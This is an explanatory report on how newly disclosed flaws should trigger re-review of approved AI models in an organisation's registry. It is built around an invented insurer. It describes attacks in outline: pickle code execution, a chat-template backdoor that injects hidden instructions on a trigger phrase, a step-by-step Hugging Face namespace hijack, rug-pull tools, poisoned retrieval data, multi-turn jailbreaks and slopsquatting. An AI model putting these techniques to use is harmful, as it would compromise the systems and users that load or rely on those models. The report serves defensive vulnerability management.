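# Keeping approved AI models under review: how newly disclosed vulnerabilities should change a model registry

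## Models, registries, approvals and vulnerability records

A model registry is an organisation's record of the AI models it holds or uses, including their versions, owners and approval status. An approval is a dated decision that a specific version of a model may be used for a given purpose in a given setting. It is based on checks made on a particular day, such as scanning the model's files for malicious code, reviewing known flaws in the software around it, or running test questions.

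People keep finding flaws after a model is approved. A software library with no known weakness in March may have a published one in June, but the registry entry for a model that depends on the library will look the same in both months. Whether the approval still holds depends on where the flaw is. A model in use is a bundle of files and programs, and a flaw can be in any of them.

### The parts of a deployed model

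The largest part of a model is usually the weights file, which holds the numbers, often billions, that training produced and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Some weights files hold more than numbers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the file formats of five widely used frameworks, the libraries used to build and run models. Some formats hold everything needed to restore a model, while others hold only weights or settings and need a separate definition of the model. The formats also differ in whether they save program objects directly or describe the model's structure as data.

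A file format that saves program objects can allow code to run when someone opens the file. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. It is the default format for PyTorch weights, according to *Pickle Scanning*, a help page from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger to the `__reduce__` method, which lets a saved object name a function for Python to call when it rebuilds the object from the file. An attacker can use this to run their own commands. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting limits the loader to arrays of numbers and other simple types, so the user must supply the model's definition separately.

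A model's weights usually come with a configuration file, often `config.json`, which describes the model's architecture so that the loading software can build the right structure for the weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares it to a software project's package manifest, the file that describes the package to other tools. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number) and turns the model's output back into text.

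Chat models also have a chat template, which turns a list of messages from the system, the user and the assistant into the single sequence of tokens that the model learned to expect. The template is needed because a language model only continues a sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which developers fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct expects instruction tags around the user's messages, while Zephyr-7B expects a label for each speaker, and either would perform much worse with the other's markers. The template is a short program. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* explains that it is written in Jinja, a language that allows loops and conditions much as Python does, and is stored with the tokenizer.

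The chat template runs on every request, before the user's text reaches the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They also stress that GGUF, a popular format, packs the weights, the tokenizer settings and the template into a single file. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, usually release only the full-precision weights. Volunteers then make the compressed GGUF versions that most people run. An organisation may therefore hold a template packaged by someone it has never heard of.

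Some models also come with loading code. Newer architectures contain components that a configuration file cannot describe, such as an unusual way of encoding word positions, so their developers ship Python files that build them. In Hugging Face's `transformers` library, these files run when the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Siddiq and colleagues point out that the code then has the same privileges as any other Python process on the machine.

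To handle requests, these files must be loaded by a serving image, which packages the necessary libraries, runtime and settings. Registry software can record which image serves a model. Course notes by KodeKloud, a training company, show an entry in Amazon's registry that links a model file to its container image. One image can serve many models, and a flaw in the image exposes all of them even though their own files have not changed.

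A 2024 flaw in `llama-cpp-python`, a library for running GGUF models, shows why it helps to keep the parts separate. The library executed chat templates without a sandbox to limit what they could do, so a malicious template could run code on the server. The defect was in the serving software, although the trigger arrived inside a model file, and fixing the library protected every model it served. Fogel and colleagues then built a different attack that also uses chat templates. Their altered template adds hidden instructions to the model's input when a chosen phrase appears. Because it runs no forbidden code, even a fully patched library executes it. An organisation that had updated its serving image would therefore still be open to the second attack.

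### Models known only by name

A customer using a hosted model has none of these parts. The provider keeps the files and runs the servers, and the customer sends text and a model name to an interface. The guarantees that come with a name vary between providers, and even between names from the same provider.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Anthropic model ID refers to one snapshot whose weights and configuration do not change. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts aliases, which are shorter names that point to the most recent snapshot. Anthropic may change the software around a model without changing its ID, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rule for picking each next token). It warns that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

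Google offers model names ending in "latest", which it points to a new model at each release after two weeks' notice by email. According to Google's changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Anyone who tested and approved that name in February approved a different model from the one the name pointed to in June. Names with version numbers are more stable, but Google has redirected those too. It deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after its release, and now sends requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

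### Registry entries and approvals

Organisations usually keep their registry in dedicated software. MLflow, an open-source example, gives every registered model a unique name and numbers its versions from 1. A version can carry free-form tags, such as `validation_status:approved`, and a link to the training run that produced it. MLflow calls this link lineage, but here the word refers more broadly to the chain of models from which a model descends by fine-tuning, merging or conversion.

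MLflow also has aliases. A team can point the alias `champion` at version 1, have its applications load `champion`, and later move the alias to version 2. Each approval applies to a specific version, so moving the alias may switch the applications to an unapproved version unless the team checks the approval status each time.

AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* describes a registry in which each model version is pending, approved or rejected. With Amazon's project templates, changing a version's status to "approved" starts an automatic deployment, and changing it from "approved" to "rejected" deploys the latest version that is still approved. The page lists no status for a temporary suspension. AWS's *Update audit (governance) information (Studio)* describes additional fields for the model's owners, appropriate uses and risks. C3 AI's *Approve Models in the Model Registry* shows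 an approval record with the model's address, version, scope and status, to which staff can attach files as evidence.

To reassess an approval, a reviewer needs its date, the exact files approved (identified in practice by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), the serving image, the intended use, and the tools and tests used to make the decision. A status of "approved" alone doesn't show which flaws the original check could have caught.

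Much of the technical part can come from an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, data, code and libraries in an AI system. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, who calls it an AI-SBOM, says an ordinary software bill of materials lists software components and may leave out training data, weights and model configuration. The AI version adds the origin of the datasets, the model's identity and architecture, the libraries used in training, and file hashes. For a closed model, the list may contain only a vendor's name, a version and a hash, because the provider does not disclose the rest.

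"Model registry" has other meanings. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a proposed government register to which developers would report their most capable models before release. Some researchers use it for public sharing platforms such as Hugging Face.

### Vulnerabilities, CVE records, severity scores and scanners

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to do something its owner did not permit, such as reading private data, altering files, stopping a service or running code. The `llama-cpp-python` flaw clearly fits this definition. Specialists disagree about whether the term also covers bad behaviour in the model itself, such as a chat model failing to follow its instructions when given a cleverly worded prompt.

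A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a public entry for one vulnerability, issued under the CVE Program with a unique number. The `llama-cpp-python` flaw is CVE-2024-34359, in which 2024 is the year and 34359 is a serial number. A record describes the flaw and names the affected product, usually with a range of versions. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity and affected-product data to some of these records. Most records that bear on AI models concern software. For instance, Digregorio and colleagues found six previously undisclosed flaws in tools for sharing models, and the resulting records include the first against the "safe mode" of Keras, another of the five frameworks. Such a record does not list an organisation's own models, so the organisation has to know which of them it loads with Keras.

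A severity score rates how serious a vulnerability is on a scale from 0 to 10. The usual method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is based on how an attacker could reach the flaw, whether they would need a password or a user's help, and how much damage would follow. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The published score is the same for everyone, even though a flaw scored 9.8 may be an emergency on an internet-facing server and a minor matter on a machine with no network connection.

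A scanner is a program that inspects files for signs of known danger. Some scanners read the list of libraries in a serving image and look up each version in a vulnerability database. Others open model files. The security company JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes one that first finds models that execute code on loading, then checks whether that code is malicious. Several scanners can check pickle files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) mentions Picklescan, ModelScan and model-unpickler, as well as the company's own Fickling. A clean result means that the scanner's rules on that date found nothing, so the approval record should include the scanner's version.

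### An invented organisation and three kinds of repeat check

The examples from here on use an invented insurance company, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The company runs 300 models on its own machines, in 12 serving images of 25 models each. It also uses 10 models hosted by outside providers. A flaw in a library puts 25 approvals in doubt if only one image contains the library, and 300 if all 12 do. For the hosted models, the company depends on what the providers tell it and what it can observe for itself.

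This report uses three of its models as recurring examples. The complaints classifier sorts customers' letters by subject and is stored as a Python pickle file. The staff chat model is an open-weight model that an employee downloaded as a single GGUF file, which includes the chat template. The hosted summariser condenses claim files. The company's software calls it by an alias, which the provider can point to a newer model.

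The company can look at these models again in three ways.

Re-matching means comparing stored inventory data with new disclosures without opening the model files. When a CVE record appears for a library, the company searches the component lists of its twelve images, finds the affected version in two, and has 50 models to consider.

Re-scanning a model means inspecting its files again with newer detection rules. For example, when the company re-scans the complaints classifier's pickle file, the updated scanner flags a function that last year's rules allowed.

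Re-testing a model means running it again on test inputs and comparing its behaviour with a limit or an earlier result. For example, after the provider moves the alias, the company sends the hosted summariser the same 200 claim files it used for the approval and counts how many summaries get the claim amount wrong.

The company can re-scan, re-match and re-test both the complaints classifier and the staff chat model. It cannot re-scan the hosted summariser because it has no file to open, and it can re-match it only against notices about the provider's service. It therefore relies mainly on re-testing the summariser. For the staff chat model, a re-match would catch a newly published flaw in the library that runs its template, provided the inventory lists that library. However, a hidden instruction in the template itself would have no CVE record to match unless somebody had already found and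 reported it.

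## Why an approved model can become unsafe later

An approval, written out in full, is a claim that version V of a model is acceptable for use U in setting S, given what people knew on date D. The insurance company's approval of its complaints classifier might contain these entries.

| Term | Entry in the approval | A change that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| V (version) | The pickle file with a particular hash | Someone puts a different file under the same name |
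| U (use) | Sorting customers' letters by subject | Staff start using the output to reject complaints |
| S (setting) | PyTorch 2.5.1 with `weights_only=True`, on an internal server | Another team installs an untrusted model on the server |
| D (date) | 3 March 2025 | A researcher publishes a flaw in PyTorch |

An approval can stop being justified in four main ways. Someone may discover a flaw that was there all along. The company may change where or how it uses the model. The model's name may come to refer to different files. Or someone may work out a new way to attack a model that has not changed.

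### New knowledge about unchanged software

PyTorch's documentation presented loading pickle files with the restrictive `weights_only` option as safe, so in early 2025 a reviewer could reasonably accept a stranger's file on that basis.

On 18 April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) published Ji'an Zhou's finding that a file could run commands on the machine even with the option switched on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier versions, and the developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists a critical severity score of 9.3, which GitHub supplied. The page has no assessment from NVD.

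PyTorch 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw, came out on 29 January 2025, according to the newsletter Weekly Project News, eleven weeks before the flaw was disclosed on 18 April. If the company approved its classifier with PyTorch 2.5.1 on 3 March, the library contained the flaw and a fixed version already existed, but the reviewers had no public report to warn them. The disclosure changed nothing on the company's servers, but the reviewers no longer had a reason to trust the loading step.

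How much this matters depends on where the file came from. If the company's own staff trained the classifier and the hash still matches, an attacker would have to replace the file to exploit the flaw. If an employee downloaded the classifier from a stranger, the option may have been the server's main protection against it. The CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), includes an assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made on the day of disclosure. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but judged that attackers could automate its use and that the technical impact would be total.

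Products that contain the same library also differ in whether a vulnerability affects them. Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* lists one release of the Debian operating system with PyTorch 1.13.1 as vulnerable and a later release with PyTorch 2.6.0 as fixed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that the flaw affects none of the software company's currently supported products.

Upgrading to 2.6.0 was only a temporary fix. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy distributed with that version, calls loading with `weights_only=True` "secure to our knowledge" but warns that it gives attackers more to target than safetensors, a more restricted file format. In January 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) described a second flaw in the option, also found by Zhou. PyTorch did not check some of the instructions and declared sizes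 in a file, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code.

This second flaw has a score of 8.8. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives its disclosure date as 27 January. The fix is in version 2.10.0, which PyTorch (2026) had announced six days earlier. If the company had re-approved its classifier in April 2025 because of the upgrade to 2.6.0, the new approval would have lost part of its basis nine months later. Converting the weights to safetensors would have removed the dependence on this option.

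Some automatic checks still treat `weights_only=True` as safe. Bandit, a tool that looks for unsafe practices in Python code, lists the option in its rule *B614* as one of two safe ways to load a PyTorch file. A reviewer who relied on that rule would have approved loading code that Zhou later showed to be exploitable.

Loading software other than PyTorch has had such flaws too. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported flaws that led NVIDIA to issue CVE-2025-23304, which it fixed in version 2.3.2 of its NeMo library. Salesforce issued CVE-2026-22584 for another flaw, and deployed its fix on 31 July 2025. Since that record has a 2026 number, a company that relied only on CVE records would probably have learned of the flaw months after it was fixed.

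People may keep using a model even after a public warning about it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one project. One flagged text classifier appeared in 449 code repositories, and developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it. Some of the flagged files may not be malicious, and finding a model's name in a project's code does not prove that anyone still runs it. Still, flagging a model on a public site is probably a poor substitute for telling its users directly.

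### Changes to the setting or the use

A software upgrade can change how a model loads even when nobody edits the company's code. Before version 2.6, PyTorch used `weights_only=False` by default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* explains that version 2.6 reversed this. The new default is safer, but the developers warned it could break existing programs.

One of the company's other models might depend on the old default because its file contains Python objects that the stricter loader cannot rebuild. The model would fail to load after the upgrade, and a developer might restore the service by setting `weights_only=False`, which PyTorch's policy forbids for untrusted files. The company would have the recommended version installed, and its component list would show no known flaw, but the model could load with less protection than the reviewers required. The reviewers would need a record of the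 loading options as well as the library versions to notice this.

The setting also changes when a model gains access to tools. Suppose the company approved its staff chat model to answer questions about office procedures, with no connection to other systems. Someone who tricked the model into ignoring its instructions could get an inappropriate answer. Later, the IT department lets the model search the claims database and send email. The same trick might then make the model send customers' medical details to an outsider, even though the GGUF file and serving image have not changed.

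Outside tools add a further difficulty because their operators can change them after the company has approved the connection. Many models reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for linking models to other software. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of the protocol's security, discusses "rug-pull" attacks, in which a tool that users already trust turns malicious. Bhatt and colleagues, whose work it reviews, traced these attacks to four causes:

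- The operator can change the tool's code on its own server.
- Nobody checks continuously that the tool is still the same.
- No change triggers a new approval.
- Users continue to trust a tool because it behaved well before.

New data can have a similar effect. The same review describes work by Radosevich and Halloran in which a model retrieves public data that an attacker has corrupted and then follows the attacker's instructions in a later session. Even a connection that only lets the staff chat model read web pages might therefore expose it to instructions from strangers. The risk is greater if the model can also send messages or alter records.

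A new use can invalidate an approval even if nothing technical changes. For example, a company may accept that its complaints classifier mislabels 4% of letters because a mislabelled letter merely goes to the wrong desk. If a manager later decides to close every letter labelled "not a complaint" automatically, the same error rate could leave customers without a reply. The original test results are still accurate, but the company approved the model for sorting letters and now needs to check whether it can safely close them.

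### When a name refers to a different model

The first section described how Google and other providers can point an alias to a newer hosted model. On a public sharing platform, a stranger can sometimes take over a name. Hugging Face identifies each model by the name of the account that published it followed by the name of the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a Unit 42 investigation, found that anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted the account. An attack could then proceed as follows:

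1. A developer publishes a useful model, and other people put its full name in their programs.
2. The developer deletes the account. The model disappears, and programs that request it receive a "not found" error.
3. An attacker registers the old account name.
4. The attacker uploads a malicious model under the old model name.
5. Programs that request the model by name start to download the attacker's files.

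The outage in the second step gives users a chance to notice that something is wrong. They may get no such warning if the developer transfers the model to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen after a company merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs continue to work. If an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's model without interruption.

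Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, and found models that Google still listed as verified although the original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their computers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. They repeated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names available for reuse. After they reported the problem to Google in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared, and it now blocks those models from being deployed.

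Customers of a cloud service may be exposed without visiting Hugging Face, because other catalogues copy or link to its models. A customer's registry might list a model as coming from Google or Microsoft when the files come from an account that neither company controls. To find such cases, reviewers need to know where the catalogue obtained the files.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), a study of iPhone software libraries, describes how, after a user renames an account, GitHub redirects requests until somebody else claims the old name and recreates the repository. GitHub has reduced the risk by retiring some popular names, including, since 2023, account and image names whose software image has more than 5,000 downloads. The tools that models use have this problem too. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) explains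 that a deleted GitHub account name becomes available after 90 days, which may let an attacker take over a tool that public directories still list.

### How pinning keeps the version fixed

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever version its name currently refers to. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which records every saved version of the files as a commit. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and history. A developer can pin a model by passing this identifier as the `revision` parameter when downloading it.

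A pinned revision gives protection even if someone else takes over the account name, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk*, a news report on the Unit 42 findings. If an attacker takes over the account and uploads different files, the new repository will not contain the requested commit, so the download fails and the program does not load the attacker's model. The developer should use the full commit identifier, since whoever controls a repository can move a branch name or version label to different files.

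A pinned download still works only while the repository exists. Unit 42 therefore recommends that organisations scan important models and copy them to storage they control. An organisation can then hash each stored file and compare the result with the approved hash before loading the model. This check would reveal a replaced file whether the attacker had taken over a Hugging Face account or broken into the organisation's own storage.

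Few of the projects researchers have examined pin the models they download to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) covered 401 open-source applications that use existing models, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version. The code dates from February 2024, so habits may have improved, and private companies may behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues extracted recurring code patterns from projects using flagged models and found none that checked a model's origin.

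For a hosted model, the customer can pin only what the provider offers, usually a dated name such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automatic checker found unpinned model names in 72 of 200 open-source systems. The researchers did not measure how many cases the checker missed, so some of the other 128 systems may also have unpinned names.

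Pinning a version preserves its flaws. A serving image pinned to PyTorch 2.5.1 will still contain CVE-2025-32434 years after the fix, and a pinned model keeps any weakness it had when the company approved it. The company still needs to look for new disclosures and decide when to update each pinned version.

### Better attacks on the same model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to ignore its restrictions. Suppose the company tested its staff chat model with 500 prompts based on published jailbreaks, and the model refused 490 of them (98%). A year later, a researcher discloses a new method that spreads a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. The company rewrites its 500 test requests in this way, and the model now refuses only 300. The earlier result is still correct for the earlier prompts, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles a kind of attack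 that the test did not include.

Attackers have become better at exploiting the staff chat model, although the model itself has not become weaker. The publication may let many people use a method that previously required expert skill. Because the company runs the model itself, it must find a remedy, such as adding a filter, restricting who can use the model or choosing another one. The provider of the hosted summariser might add a filter without changing the model's name.

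*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures one ordinary error that attackers can exploit. When language models write code, they sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Anyone who follows the model's recommendation then installs the attacker's package.

The researchers compared five models and found 104 package names that all five had invented. In April 2026 they sent an earlier, longer list to the security staff of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and to Socket, a security company. The list included 18 names for npm, the equivalent collection for JavaScript, and Socket concluded that outsiders could register 12 of them. PyPI's staff reported that 41 of the Python names could be registered but did not say which ones.

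A reviewer might at first have counted these invented names as harmless mistakes, since trying to install a nonexistent package only produces an error message. The mistakes become dangerous once an attacker can predict and register the names. Replacing one of the five models with another would not remove the risk from names that both produce. The people who run the package collections can block the names, and the company can require its programmers to check every package before installing it.

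### Was the approval wrong from the start?

Suppose the company approved its staff chat model in January, and in November a researcher finds a backdoor in its weights. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model file still has the same hash, and the company has not changed the server or how it uses the model.

In this case the model was already unsafe when the reviewers approved it in January, but they had no evidence of the backdoor, although they had made the checks the company required. Their approval was justified at the time, but they can no longer rely on it after the discovery in November. If someone had published a warning the previous December and the reviewers had overlooked it, the approval would have been a mistake from the start. Including the date in the claim lets the company distinguish bad luck from a poor review.

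The distinction also affects how far back the company should investigate. Whoever planted the backdoor could have used it from the first day, so the company needs to examine the model's activity since January. If the model became unsafe when the IT department connected it to the claims database in June, the investigation can begin in June. A new jailbreak is harder to date because someone may have used it privately before the researcher published it. For each finding, the registry should therefore record the date of discovery and the earliest date an attacker could have exploited the problem.

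### Flaws in a neighbouring model

A server might run both the complaints classifier and a newly downloaded translation model. If the translation model's file contains malicious code that runs when the server loads the file, that code may be able to read the letters that customers send, replace the classifier's file or change its answers, even though the classifier's original file was sound.

The classifier's approval is then in doubt because the setting has changed. Moving the same file to a clean server could make it acceptable again, once the company has confirmed its hash, but this would not help with a backdoored model because the backdoor would move with it.

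How far the damage spreads depends on how well the server separates the models. In the Vertex AI test, Saraf and Balassiano reached a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. In the Azure test, Unit 42 obtained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model, which gave it a first point of entry to the customer's Azure environment. For this reason, PyTorch recommends running untrusted models in isolation.

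Models that use the same serving image do not necessarily share a running server. If each of the company's 25 models in one image runs in its own container, an attack on one should not immediately give access to the other 24. If they all run in one process, a single malicious file may compromise all of them. The registry therefore needs to record which models run together as well as which use the same image.

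### Loss of accuracy and loss of security

A model can get worse without being attacked. Suppose the company begins to sell pet insurance, and customers start writing about vets and vaccinations. The complaints classifier was trained on letters about cars and houses, so its error rate rises from 4% to 15%. Specialists call such a change in inputs data drift. The classifier's file is the same and its software may have no known flaws, but it was approved based on tests with letters unlike those the company now receives.

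Updating PyTorch would not correct these errors. The company might retrain the classifier on recent letters, which would produce a new version that needs its own approval. CVE-2025-32434 had no effect on how well any model sorted letters, so a company would need to monitor CVE records to learn of that flaw, as well as its own error rates to notice the trouble with pet insurance.

The two problems can overlap when people have a reason to cause errors. A model that selects suspicious insurance claims for investigation may become less accurate because honest customers have begun to claim for different things, or because fraudsters have learned which wording avoids attention. The drop could look the same in both cases. Retraining on recent claims might correct for the change in honest claims, but fraudsters can test the new model and change their wording again.

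## What counts as a vulnerability in a model, and who records it

The insurance company can reconsider an approval only if it learns of a flaw in the model. For ordinary software it can watch for new CVE records, but a flaw in a model may never get one. The organisations that issue the records decide which flaws get one, and specialists disagree about which problems in a model should qualify.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the program as a voluntary, international effort. Researchers, suppliers and customers can use its shared numbers to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. The program authorises other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign the numbers. By August 2026 there were more than 530 CNAs, including GitHub and Microsoft, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization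 to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026).

### NVIDIA's case against CVE records for models

NVIDIA makes AI chips and also publishes software for building and running models. In a blog post, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, it argues that a CVE record should almost never name a model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The record exists so that people can find the weakness and fix it.
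2. Some proposed records for models really describe defects in the software that loads or serves them, so the record should name that software.
3. Others describe tampering, such as altered weights or a compromised repository. Supply-chain controls, such as checks on where a file came from, deal with these better than CVE records do.
4. The rest describe statistical behaviour that comes with machine learning, such as memorising training data or misreading a deliberately altered image. The model is doing the calculation it learned to do, so nothing in it has failed.
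5. CVE records should therefore name frameworks and applications.

NVIDIA compares the model to the database in an SQL injection attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. The database runs the commands correctly, and the fault is in the web application, which should have stopped a visitor's text from reaching the database as a command.

For doubtful cases, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a record would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It allows one exception, when an attacker backdoors the weights by planting malicious examples in the training data. Those weights are a distinct file that a record could identify, but NVIDIA believes supply-chain checks are often the better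 remedy even then.

The argument is convincing for flaws in the software that loads models. CVE-2025-32434 was a defect in PyTorch, and one upgrade fixed it for every model that PyTorch loaded. The insurance company would have learned nothing more from three hundred separate records for its models.

The comparison with a database is weaker for language models. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens and often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious, according to the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The application developer can limit the damage, for instance by denying the model access to email, but cannot remove the weakness from outside the model.

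Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the publisher's application. The publisher therefore can't prevent leaks of training data by restricting the application, even though NVIDIA blames such leaks on applications that allow too many queries or return too much detail. If an insurer released the weights of a model that had memorised customers' letters, a query limit would not protect the letters, and the insurer could fix the problem only by changing the weights in a new version.

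### How the CVE Program treats AI flaws

The CVE Program set up a working group to decide when a flaw involving AI should get a CVE number. In an update of 22 January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that the group's survey on the question had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group was also trying to distinguish between terms that people used loosely, such as model, system, architecture and parameters.

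Its guidance, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, appeared as a blog post on 18 February 2025. The next day, the CVE Program (2025) described plans to collect comments from CNAs and other AI groups. By October the working group had drafted a longer playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, and bugs in how software rebuilds a model from a file. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board still wanted more precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit.

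MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE Program, also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. A CVE record can cite a CWE entry to show what kind of mistake caused the flaw. CWE-1427 covers prompt injection. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines it as a product building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the language model unable to tell users' input from the developer's instructions. This definition places the mistake in the product that builds the prompt, as NVIDIA would.

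CIRCL also reproduces the records that cite this entry. One of them, CVE-2024-3303, describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing code and tracking work on it. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (GitLab's term for a task or discussion). The record includes a medium severity score of 6.4 and advice to upgrade to a fixed version. It lists GitLab as the affected product and does not mention which language model GitLab used. The case shows that prompt injection can be a specific, fixable flaw when it depends on how one application handles text.

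MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (CWE-1446) lists four weaknesses unique to AI: poor handling of deliberately altered inputs, failure to check a generative model's output, prompt injection, and insecure settings for running a model. CWE-1446 is only a heading, so MITRE forbids CNAs to cite it as the cause of a vulnerability.

MITRE's notes on the category lend some support to both sides. Many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities are common mistakes found in all kinds of software, which fits NVIDIA's view. However, MITRE generally defines a weakness by the insecure behaviour it produces, whether the cause is design, code, configuration or data. Under that definition, NVIDIA cannot rule out a behaviour as a weakness merely because a model learned it from data.

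A CNA's own policy may determine which flaws its customers can find in CVE records. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its products but excludes jailbreaks, false statements by a model and other problems of model behaviour, which it asks people to report through separate channels. It also generally assigns no number to flaws on its own servers, because the numbers are mainly for software it distributes. If the insurance company's hosted summariser came from a provider with the same policy, the provider could fix a serious flaw in it without a CVE record appearing.

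Few CVE records concern attacks on models themselves. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed about 1.57% of them, roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Around two-thirds of those described ordinary flaws in the software and other components that AI systems depend on. The rest, about 0.52% of all records, described attacks on models, such as deceptive inputs. The percentages are approximate because automatic sorting makes mistakes, but they suggest that a company watching CVE records will learn much more about its AI libraries than about the behaviour of its models.

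### Reports for other AI flaws

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE, CWE and NVD work for static flaws in code but miss flaws that arise from a model's behaviour or training data. It calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw", which it defines as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a stated or implied policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have caused harm yet. If the hosted summariser regularly dropped the word "not" from medical reports, it would have a flaw even though nobody could use the error to break into anything.

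The researchers compared 12 existing systems for reporting such problems, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields, while the one for MITRE's ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI, had 53. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. Most systems asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the reporter had accessed it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product). Developers told the researchers they need these details to fix a flaw. A company checking its registry would need them too, since its approval covers one version in one setting.

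Sharing reports is the larger problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A person who discovers a jailbreak that works on many models has to report it to each developer separately. If they tell only one, the insurance company may not learn how the jailbreak affects its own staff chat model.

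To reduce this work, the researchers built FLARE-AI, an online form with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design, but has yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports that a company could search, so the company would have to wait for one of the recipients to publish.

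### Four flaws as test cases

Suppose a stranger uploads a text classifier whose pickle file runs commands on any computer that loads it. NVIDIA would assign any CVE record to the loading software, which makes sense when that software has a defect, as PyTorch did in CVE-2025-32434. But a program that loads the file with `weights_only=False` runs the commands by design, so the file is dangerous even though the software has no defect to repair. A company that keeps a model registry needs to know which file to avoid, and it is more likely to learn this from a scanner or a list of scanned models such as Insights DB than from a CVE record.

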